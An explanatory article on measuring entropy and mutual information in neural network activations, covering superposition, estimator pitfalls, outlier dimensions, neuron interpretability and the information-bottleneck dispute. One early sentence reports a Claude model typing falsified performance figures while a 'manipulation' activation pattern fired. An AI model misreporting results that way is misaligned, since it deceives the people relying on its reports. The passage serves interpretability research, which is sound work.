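# Entropy and Mutual Information as Tools for Finding Informative Subspaces in Neural Network Activations

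## What it means for part of an activation to carry information

In information theory, entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, and mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks apply both to *activations*, the vectors of numbers that a network produces at each layer as it processes an input. They want to know which parts of those vectors carry information about a property of the input, such as the language of a text or the truth of a statement.

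Activations are too large to read whole. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers and produces 768 numbers at each of them for every token (a word or piece of a word). A text of a thousand tokens therefore yields over nine million numbers, and the vectors of large models have thousands or tens of thousands of dimensions. A part with only a few dimensions is easier to inspect, to monitor while the model runs, and to edit. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) has examples of each, using patterns in the activations of its Claude models that correspond to single words. The pattern for "ERROR" was active when a model read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out. The pattern for "manipulation" became active while a model typed falsified performance figures. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" as a model worked out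 how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is organised around first finding the component responsible for a behaviour and then intervening on it.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector for each token position, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as a sum (leaving out some rescaling steps):

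a(ℓ) = a(0) + Σₖ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], for k = 1 to ℓ

Here a(0) is the starting vector for the token. Attn(k) is the output of layer k's attention module, which moves information between token positions, and MLP(k) is the output of layer k's MLP, which works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, because these terms are added together, a layer can send different information to different later layers by writing it into different subspaces, where it stays until another layer cancels it. *Talking Heads* gives an example, a channel in GPT-2 that occupies only three dimensions.

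A small example shows what a subspace is. Suppose an activation has three dimensions and equals a = (5, 0, 2). The three numbers are its coordinates in a *basis*, a set of reference axes. A *direction* is a vector of length 1, for instance u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Projecting the activation onto it gives a single number:

u · a = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 3

A *subspace* is the set of all combinations of a few directions. Together, u and v = (0, 0, 1) span a plane. If U is the matrix with u and v as its columns, the activation has coordinates Uᵀa = (3, 2) within the plane, and its part in the plane is UUᵀa = 3u + 2v = (1.8, 2.4, 2). The remainder, (3.2, −2.4, 0), is at right angles to the plane, which is why this operation has the name *orthogonal projection*. No other point of the plane lies closer to a. (The short formula works only because u and v are themselves at right angles.)

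The choice of basis is not arbitrary inside an MLP block, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, or neuron, separately. The residual stream has no such function, so one could rotate the entire stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. In theory, then, a single residual-stream coordinate is no more likely to hold information than any other direction. In practice, the coordinates do differ somewhat from other directions, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

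A further complication is *superposition*. A 768-dimensional vector has at most 768 mutually orthogonal directions, but a network may represent many more features (properties of the input) by using directions that are only almost orthogonal. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a list of features into a shorter vector and then recover it. When most features were present at once, the networks kept only as many features as they had dimensions. When each feature was rare, they stored more features than dimensions. Features stored along non-orthogonal directions interfere with one another. For example, if three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, a vector of length 1 along one direction projects to −0.5 on each of the other two, even though their features are absent. When the paper appeared, it was unclear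 how much of this applied to large networks.

*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) are an attempt to undo superposition. An SAE is a separate network trained on unlabeled activations to approximate each one as a ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, where the dᵢ are directions from a large learned dictionary and most of the fᵢ are zero on any one input. The original network may not compute with the same features even if the reconstruction is good, and Barez and colleagues caution that many SAE features may be non-causal or illusory.

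### Entropy, mutual information and their relatives

The *entropy* of a variable X is its average uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result.

*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty that remains in Y, on average, once X is known:

H(Y | X) = Σ p(x) H(Y | X = x)

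Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of a listener's sight and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten, whether the coin landed heads or tails. After the report, the listener's uncertainty about the coin is 0.47 bits, the same as for the biased coin above.

*Mutual information* (MI) is the difference between the uncertainty before and after:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The friend's report therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the coin. The friend is right 90% of the time but provides just over half of the available information, so accuracy is not the same as the fraction of information carried. MI is symmetric in X and Y. It is zero only when the two are independent, so it is sensitive to every kind of dependence, including nonlinear dependence. MI with a label cannot exceed the label's entropy.

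Activations are continuous, and for a continuous variable with density f the sum becomes an integral, the *differential entropy*:

h(X) = −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx

Unlike the entropy of a discrete variable, differential entropy depends on the units of measurement and can be negative. A uniform distribution over a width w has differential entropy log₂ w. If a coin rolls to rest at a uniformly random point along a one-metre ruler, its position has a differential entropy of 0 bits in metres and 6.64 bits in centimetres. On a half-metre ruler, it would be −1 bit in metres. A single differential entropy is therefore hard to interpret, and two can be compared only in the same units. MI does not depend on the units, because they cancel when one entropy is subtracted from the other. If the coin always stops in the left half of the metre ruler on heads and in the right half on tails, its position carries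 0 − (−1) = 1 bit about the toss in metres, and 6.64 − 5.64 = 1 bit in centimetres.

*Total correlation* extends the idea from two variables to many:

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

If three coins are glued to a rod so that they always show the same face, each has 1 bit of entropy. Their entropies sum to 3 bits, but their joint entropy is only 1 bit. The difference, 2 bits, is their total correlation. Total correlation is zero only when all the variables are independent, and for two variables it equals their mutual information.

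All these formulas assume the probabilities are known. A researcher has only a sample of activations and must estimate the probabilities from it, which is hard when there are many dimensions.

### Where the randomness comes from

The same text produces the same activation every time, apart from small numerical effects, so a single activation has no entropy in the sense above. The randomness comes from the choice of inputs. The researcher draws texts from a dataset, picks token positions by some rule, and records the activation at each position. Every entropy and MI value therefore depends on the dataset and the rule as well as the network.

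How much information a direction carries depends on the dataset. A direction that perfectly separates English from French carries 1 bit about the language on a dataset with equal amounts of each, but none on a dataset of English alone, where the label has zero entropy, even though the network is unchanged. The choice of token positions matters too. A direction that marks the ends of sentences varies across a whole text but hardly at all across a collection of final tokens. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, at layer 25, the share of activation variance along the direction separating true from false statements ranged from 0.49% on one task to 29.30% on another.

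Two well-known lines of work with "entropy" in their names concern the entropy of the model's output prediction, not of its activations. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and this distribution has an entropy for each input. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) computes this entropy at every layer by passing the intermediate activation straight to the model's output stage. The entropy rises and falls with the number of plausible next tokens (rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 in four models). The calculation uses each activation only to produce a prediction and does not measure how activations vary across inputs. Either entropy can therefore be high while the other is zero. A model that gives a probability of 1 to a different token on every input has zero output entropy each time, although its activations vary a great deal. A model whose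 activation never changed could still give two tokens a probability of one half each on every input, in which case its output entropy would be 1 bit and its activation entropy would be zero.

The same applies to "entropy neurons", which Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied in models of up to 7 billion parameters in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. These neurons write into directions that have almost no direct effect on the token scores. Their contribution lengthens the residual-stream vector, the final normalisation step shrinks the whole vector, and the scores of all tokens move closer together. The model becomes less confident but usually still predicts the same token. The name refers to this effect on the output and does not imply that the neurons' own values have high entropy or carry much information about the text.

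### Variation, content and use

A subspace may be called informative because its values vary a lot, because they vary with some property of interest, or because the network uses them. Entropy measures how much the values vary, and mutual information with a label measures how strongly they depend on that label. Testing whether the network uses the subspace requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activation and observes the output. The usual method is *subspace patching*, which replaces the activation's component in that subspace with the component from another input.

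The three need not coincide, even in a tiny network. Suppose a network classifies statements as true or false, half of the statements are true, and the network's activation has three dimensions. The first holds the statement's length, which takes eight equally common values and is independent of whether the statement is true. The second, the spare copy, holds +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer reads it. The third, the working copy, holds +0.01 or −0.01, and its sign determines the network's output.

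| Dimension | Entropy | MI with truth | Answers that change after patching from a statement of opposite truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 bits | 0 bits | none |
| Spare copy | 1 bit | 1 bit | none |
| Working copy | 1 bit | 1 bit | all |

Ranking by entropy puts length first. Ranking by variance puts the working copy last, with a variance ten thousand times smaller than the spare copy's. MI rules out length but cannot separate the two copies, and a better estimator would not help, because on every input the copies differ only by a change of scale. The relevant difference is in the weights of the later layers, which the calculation does not use.

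Large networks show similar gaps. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that the 2 highest-variance directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream hold 90% of the variance after block 3. Keeping only the top 8 directions, which hold about 95% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity from 47 to 3,441. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.) Keeping the top 256, which hold about 99.9%, still left perplexity at 145. Salfati removed the other directions at every block from 3 to 8, so damage at one block may have compounded at the next, and the figures overstate the effect of removing them at a single layer. The results are still evidence against treating low-variance directions as noise.

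Patterns tied to words make up a small part of Claude's activations but have a large effect on its answers. Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* assigns each token in the vocabulary the direction that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Combinations of a few of these directions (typically no more than 25) account for at most 10% of activation variance. Because the directions outnumber the dimensions and may together span the whole space, these combinations do not form a subspace in the strict sense. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, then replaced that item's concept in the activations with another. Swapping only the part made of word directions, a median of 6–7% of a concept's variance, brought the new item into the model's top five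 answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the concept at equal strength did so in 5%.

The researchers chose the directions for their effect on output words, so some influence on naming was expected. The effect on other tasks is more informative. When Anthropic removed the most active directions, performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, but the model still wrote fluently. Whether the model uses a direction also depends on the task. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one, the model named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

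An activation can carry information about the answer that the model does not use, and the model may also use activations that carry little information about the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) tests for both cases in an image model trained to count shapes, using linear probes (simple classifiers) to read the count from the activations of single image patches. In the final layers, probes on patches that contained a shape were over 90% accurate, but replacing those activations with ones from another image did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but the same replacement could change an answer of 1 to 2. The final-layer result clearly shows information that the model does not use. The middle-layer result is weaker evidence that the model uses activations with little information, because a linear probe can miss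 information that MI would count.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE with 16,384 features to analyze a probe that reads truth from the language model Gemma-2-9B. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. The top of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both changed up to 27% of answers, against 6% for an equal number that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The 27% is partly a result of selection, since those features were chosen in part because the answer was sensitive to them. The 6% is more instructive, because it means that much of what the probe relies on has little effect on the model's answers. The gap between decodability and causal influence also varies between models. In *Linear Representations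 of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the category above a given concept was linearly decodable in all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the same directions had only weak control over the predicted words.

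## Measuring the entropy of each dimension, and why the basis matters

The simplest way to look for informative parts of an activation is to examine its dimensions one at a time. A researcher runs the network on a sample of inputs and records the activation at each chosen position, which gives one column of numbers per dimension. For one layer of GPT-2 small and 10,000 positions, there are 768 columns of 10,000 numbers. The researcher then estimates the entropy of each column and sorts the dimensions by entropy. The method needs no labels and very little computation.

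One way to estimate the entropy is to assume that the column follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, in which case

h = ½ log₂(2πeσ²) ≈ 2.05 + log₂ σ

Doubling the standard deviation adds exactly 1 bit. Since σ is the only quantity in the formula, ranking dimensions this way gives the same order as ranking them by variance. The formula also sets a ceiling, because no distribution with the same variance has a higher entropy than the Gaussian. (The shortfall of a real column below that ceiling is its *negentropy*.)

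The other way is to make a histogram. The researcher divides the range of values into bins of width Δ, counts how many values fall in each, and applies the formula for discrete entropy to the proportions. If the bins are narrow, a bin at x has a probability of about f(x)Δ, where f is the density, so

H ≈ −Σ f(x)Δ log₂(f(x)Δ) ≈ h − log₂ Δ

Binned entropy is never negative, but each halving of the bin width Δ adds 1 bit. Saying that a neuron has 6 bits of entropy therefore means little without also giving the bin width.

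### An example in which noise ranks above signal

Consider two independent dimensions. Dimension A is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. Dimension B stores the answer to a yes/no question as +1 or −1, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Half the answers are yes.

h(A) = 2.05 + log₂ 10 = 5.37 bits

h(B) = 1 + 2.05 + log₂ 0.1 = −0.27 bits

The 1 in the second line is the entropy of the answer. It is added in full because the clusters at +1 and −1 do not overlap. Once the answer is known, the entropy of B falls to −1.27 bits, so B carries 1 bit of information about the question. A carries no information about the question, but it has the highest entropy by more than five bits.

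In a real network, the values of A would depend on the input, since the network has no other source of variation, so "noise" here means variation unrelated to the question. High entropy shows only that a dimension's values are widely spread in its own units, not that they track a property of interest or that a later layer uses them.

Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation removes the effect of units but does not fix the ranking. A then has an entropy of 2.05 bits and B has −0.28 bits. After this rescaling, a Gaussian dimension always has the highest possible entropy, so dimensions with clusters or long tails, which are often the interesting ones, rank lower.

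In Llama and Qwen models, the scale of an MLP neuron's activations is arbitrary. The neuron's value is the product of two terms, only one of which passes through a nonlinear function. Doubling the weights that produce the other term and halving the neuron's output weights would leave the model's output unchanged on every input, but would raise the neuron's differential entropy by 1 bit.

The measured entropy also depends on the choice of bins. With bins of width 0.01, A has 12.01 bits and B has 6.37, the same gap as before. With bins of width 1, which are much wider than the noise in B, B's entropy depends on where the bins start. If the bins are centred on whole numbers, each cluster falls into a single bin and B has 1 bit. If the bin edges lie on whole numbers, they cut each cluster in half and B has 2 bits.

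Giving every dimension 1,000 bins stretched over its own range makes the ranking insensitive to units, but it also hides most of the difference. On a sample of 10,000 inputs, A would score about 9.0 bits and B about 8.2. Bins with equal numbers of values in each are no use at all for ranking, since every continuous dimension then gets the same score. (All these figures are also subject to sampling error.)

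### Near-zero entropy

A binned entropy close to zero is easier to interpret, because it means that almost all the values fell into one bin and the dimension was nearly constant on the sample. Usually such a dimension is a dead neuron, which outputs zero for every input. Removing a dead neuron doesn't change the network's output, and an engineer can replace a constant neuron by adding its contribution to the next layer's bias (a fixed number that the layer adds anyway). Binned entropy is better for finding these neurons than differential entropy, which is minus infinity for any neuron that outputs exactly zero on some fraction of inputs, as many neurons with the common ReLU function do.

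A low entropy score can be misleading if the bins are too coarse. In the earlier example of a true/false classifier, the working copy took the values +0.01 and −0.01. Both would fall into a bin of width 0.1 centred on zero, so the dimension that determined every answer would have a measured entropy of 0 bits.

The neuron may also respond to something rare. A neuron that outputs 5 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest has an entropy of 0.011 bits. If it fires exactly when a certain property is present, the property's entropy is also 0.011 bits, and the neuron carries all the information about whether the property is present. A neuron that fires on one input in a million will look dead in 99 out of 100 samples of 10,000 inputs.

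Saletta and Ferretti (2021), in *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings*, found interesting neurons among those with low entropy. They trained small autoencoders (networks that compress an input and reconstruct it) on vectors representing Java methods, the named blocks of code in a Java program. For each neuron, they sorted its activations on 10,000 random methods into 1,000 equal intervals between zero and the maximum, then computed an entropy score. Many neurons scored almost zero because they almost never activated. Another large group had high scores, and they judged these neurons "barely useful" for characterising programs. A smaller group scored between 0 and 1 and was inactive on most methods but active on a few.

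The researchers then took nine of the low-scoring neurons and looked at which methods activated each one most strongly. For one neuron, the top methods came from the same code repository and had similar names, mostly variations on "find by" and "get by". For another, the researchers read the top methods' source code but could not recognise any shared property. The study is suggestive, but it does not establish how often low-scoring neurons are meaningful.

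Saletta and Ferretti turned the bin counts into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each count before normalising, so the scores are also not ordinary entropies. Two bins with counts of 60 and 50 have proportions of 55% and 45%, but a softmax gives them probabilities of more than 99.99% and less than 0.01%. The scores are comparable with each other but not with entropies from other studies.

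Entropy might also help decide which parts of a network to remove. Wang and Chen (2019) tried this with whole layers of image classifiers in *Neurons Activation Visualization and Information Theoretic Analysis*. They averaged each neuron's output over test images of one class, applied a softmax across the neurons of a layer, and took the entropy of the result. This measures how evenly activity is spread across the layer, rather than how much any neuron varies. In a poorly performing network with four fully connected layers, the entropy rose at the second layer instead of falling. Deleting that layer raised accuracy from 39% to 63%, and deleting another raised it to 66%.

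The improvement may have little to do with entropy. Among the networks that Wang and Chen considered well trained, those with fewer fully connected layers were also more accurate (77% with two layers and 72% with six). They did not report the effect of deleting a layer with normal entropy, which would show whether the deleted layer's entropy mattered or only the number of layers.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

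Some residual-stream coordinates take values far outside the usual range. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found the most extreme values in a few fixed coordinates at particular tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur in coordinates 2100 and 4743, only at the starting token, whatever that token is. GPT-2 also has them only at the starting token.

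A few such values can move a dimension to either end of the ranking, depending on the estimator. Suppose a coordinate's values have a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 0, except at the first token of every 500-token text, where the mean is 1,000. Its true differential entropy is 2.07 bits, barely more than the 2.05 bits it would have without the outliers. But its overall standard deviation is about 45, so the Gaussian formula gives 7.53 bits. With a histogram of 1,000 bins spanning the coordinate's range, the outliers lower the estimate instead. They widen each bin from less than 0.01 to about 1, so nearly all the ordinary values fall into a few bins and the estimate drops from 9.0 bits to 2.1.

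Variance has the same problem as the Gaussian formula. Salfati found that two directions hold 90% of the variance in GPT-2's residual stream, but this may be largely due to massive activations if the sample included starting tokens.

These values carry very little information about the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) examined Qwen3-4B, which does not add a special token at the start of its input, so the massive activation cannot be that token's fixed starting vector. After the massive activation emerged at a particular layer, the vector at the affected token pointed in nearly the same direction for different inputs and kept a stable length through the middle layers. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts earlier research in which setting massive activations to zero severely damaged a model, but setting them to their average over many inputs did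 little harm. The network still seems to need a large constant in that position. It is therefore sensible to exclude these tokens before ranking dimensions, or to analyse them separately.

Discarding every outlier dimension would be a mistake, because some are useful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied outlier dimensions in the last layer of many language models and found that they boost the prediction of frequent words. When a frequent word does not fit the context, the other dimensions counterbalance the boost. Removing very few of the outlier dimensions significantly affected the models' performance.

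### The same information on rotated axes

Ranking dimensions is useful only if the axes are meaningful. In the earlier example, a researcher could rotate the axes by 45 degrees and measure C = (A + B)/√2 and D = (B − A)/√2 instead of A and B.

| Dimension | Standard deviation | Differential entropy | MI with the yes/no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5.37 bits | 0 bits |
| B | 1.0 | −0.27 bits | 1 bit |
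| C | 7.1 | 4.88 bits | 0.007 bits |
| D | 7.1 | 4.88 bits | 0.007 bits |

The joint entropy of the pair is 5.09 bits before and after the rotation, since a rotation does not stretch or squeeze the space. No information is lost either, because (C + D)/√2 gives back B exactly. But C and D have the same entropy, and each alone carries less than a hundredth of a bit about the answer. A researcher who checked them one at a time would conclude that the network had not stored the answer.

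The single-dimension entropies now sum to 9.75 bits, about 4.7 bits more than the joint entropy. This excess is the total correlation, which was zero for A and B. It is large because C and D both consist mostly of A, so each nearly determines the other.

Dependence on the basis is a serious objection to ranking residual stream coordinates by entropy, because rotating the whole stream would change their entropies but need not change what the model does. Massive activations occur at fixed coordinates in a trained model, so the coordinates are not completely interchangeable, but this is weak support for treating each one as a unit of meaning.

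The objection does not apply to MLP neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately and so fixes the axes. Researchers disagree on the empirical question of whether each neuron also has a meaning that a person could state.

### Do individual neurons have a single meaning?

For several years, researchers usually did not consider individual neurons a meaningful basis for interpreting a network. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition offered an explanation, since a network that represents more features than it has neurons must use some neurons for several features.

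*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how many neurons a model needs for one narrow task, making a verb agree with its subject. After the words "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should rate "are" as more likely than "is". The researchers scored each unit's influence on this gap in likelihood, kept the highest-scoring units, and held the others at their average values. They then measured how much of the gap remained on 40 held-out sentence pairs for each of four sentence types.

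The most useful comparison is between the neuron values in MLP blocks and the outputs of those same blocks, after a matrix has mixed the neurons into residual-stream coordinates. Circuits (sets of units sufficient for the task) were about 100 times smaller when they were made of neurons. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference, and disabling them removed almost all of it. This counts the same neuron at two token positions twice. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons. SAE features did no better than neurons.

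This is good evidence that the neuron axes suit the model's computation better than the residual-stream axes do. It is weaker evidence about meaning, since a neuron in the agreement circuit could also have an unrelated function on other text. In a second experiment, which comes closer to testing meaning, the researchers rescaled a single neuron in layer 23 on 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, this switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

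In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers in the field had misread their evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition. In the essay, Cammarata attributes the messiness of Inception v1 to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review.

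Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. By contrast, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, by its most generous measure.

The new estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. One neuron in the essay first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one job with offshoots, but a stricter judge could reasonably count two. *Media Monitor* also reports doubts from two other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay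 little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this *mixture-of-experts* model, a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single computational role or one that far outweighed the rest. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

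It is unclear how far the sparsity result generalises. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These figures are compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because choosing between two forms of a verb is a much narrower task than predicting the next token in full. However, they suggest that a complete account of even one prediction would involve a great many neurons.

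The same study found that the choice of inputs affects how selective a neuron looks. Expert neurons looked unusually selective when inneratom-ai measured them only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead of the router, so the sorting accounted for much of their apparent selectivity. The test did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

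Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, approach the question through neurons' outputs. Whatever input makes a neuron fire, it adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so it can respond to unrelated inputs and still have one effect. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

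The words "at once" matter because a neuron could pass this test while contributing one concept on some inputs and an unrelated one on others. A neuron with a clear effect on the output can also be hard to read as a measurement of the input. For example, a high value of the "John" neuron does not reveal whether the text is about passwords or the Bible. This may partly explain a mixed result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Neurons selected without training generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

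Neurons could be meaningful even if superposition is common elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers working near full capacity use superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the layer sizes in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer has 14,336 neurons writing into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be orthogonal.

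Even if neurons turn out to be good units, entropy is a poor way to choose among them. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence at extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Entropy averages over all inputs, so it gives 94% of its weight to the activations in between.

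## Estimating entropy and mutual information from a sample of activations

MI avoids some of the problems of ranking dimensions by entropy, but the researcher has to choose a second variable. Using the network's input requires no labels, but in a deterministic network, its MI with the activations is usually either infinite or the same at every layer. It is therefore little help in finding which layers or directions keep the most information about the input.

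### Every layer carries all the information about the input

Let X be the input and T the activation it produces at some layer. Suppose X is continuous, for instance a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and T = 2X. If a researcher sorts T into 1,000 equal bins, X determines the bin, so the mutual information (MI) between X and the binned T is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. With a million bins it is about 20 bits, and it grows without limit as the bins shrink. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, point out that the MI between X and T is infinite for practically all continuous cases of interest, whatever the network's weights.

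Text is discrete, so its entropy H(X) is finite, and so is the MI between the text and its activations. But if different texts always produce different activations (that is, if the map from text to activations is *injective*), the activation identifies the text and the MI equals H(X). *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that this is almost always true of decoder-only transformers, the kind behind most current language models.

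The proof uses the squared distance between the last-token activations of two different prompts, which is a very smooth function of the model's weights. A function this smooth is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve has no area. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same activation, and gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set with none. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two words identical embeddings.

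Tests on real models are consistent with this. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from one layer's activations at all its token positions, and it reconstructed every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 small. Rounding can cause collisions. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found none in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a small number with 4 bits.

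MI with the input therefore cannot show where information lies. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. The MI is H(X) after both layers, even though this difference could matter a great deal to anything reading the activation. Measuring MI on smaller parts of the activation does not help either, because a finite set of distinct points stays distinct when projected onto almost any direction. In exact arithmetic, a single randomly chosen direction therefore also carries all H(X) bits.

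### The information-plane dispute

This problem led to a long argument about how neural networks learn. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted each layer of a small network as a point on an *information plane*, whose axes are the layer's MI with the input and its MI with the correct output. They reported that the network first fitted the data and then, in a much slower second phase, its layers lost information about the input. They linked this *compression* to the network's ability to generalise to new data.

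Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with ReLU activations instead of tanh, and the compression phase disappeared. A reply on the peer-review site OpenReview, which *Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes, said that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". But both sides had relied mainly on binning, according to *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

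The MI that changed during training was between the input and the *binned* activation, which equals the entropy of the bins because the input determines the bin. The MI between the input and the layer itself should not have changed if the network was injective. Suppose there are 1,024 equally common inputs, and early in training each produces an activation in its own bin. The binned MI is then 10 bits. If training gathers the activations into two tight groups of equal size, each in its own bin, the binned MI falls to 1 bit, even though the 1,024 activations may all still be different. The activation function matters because tanh flattens out near −1 and +1, so large inputs to it pile up in the outermost bins, whereas ReLU has no upper limit.

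*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the earlier experiments had been tracking the clustering of inputs from the same class. Clustering is a real and interesting change in the network, so the original plots were not meaningless. However, the paper also found evidence that compression may not cause generalisation.

### Limiting the resolution

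To get a useful answer, one has to limit how finely an observer can read the activation. Goldfeld and colleagues did this by adding Gaussian noise Z to each layer. Once the input is fixed, only the noise remains uncertain, so

I(X; T + Z) = h(T + Z) − h(Z)

where T is the layer's value before its own noise, and for simplicity the layers below it have none. For one direction along which the activations are Gaussian with standard deviation s, and noise of standard deviation σ, this equals ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²). If s is ten times σ, the direction carries 3.3 bits. Halving the noise adds almost 1 bit, so the result depends on σ much as binned entropy depends on the bin width.

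If the noise is part of the network, so that later layers receive the noisy values, the MI describes a limit that the network itself faces. If the researcher adds noise only when measuring, the researcher chooses the resolution, and the network may be able to use finer differences. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) draws this distinction and favours noisy networks. Similarly, if a network computes with only a small set of values, the bins are part of the computation and the researcher doesn't have to choose an arbitrary width.

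Adding noise to networks has not settled whether they compress during training. Butakov and colleagues trained a noisy network to recognise handwritten digits and saw several phases of fitting and compression. But Greenewald, Kingsbury and Yu saw little change in MI when they trained a noisy network on the same digits in *High-Dimensional Smoothed Entropy Estimation via Dimensionality Reduction* (2023).

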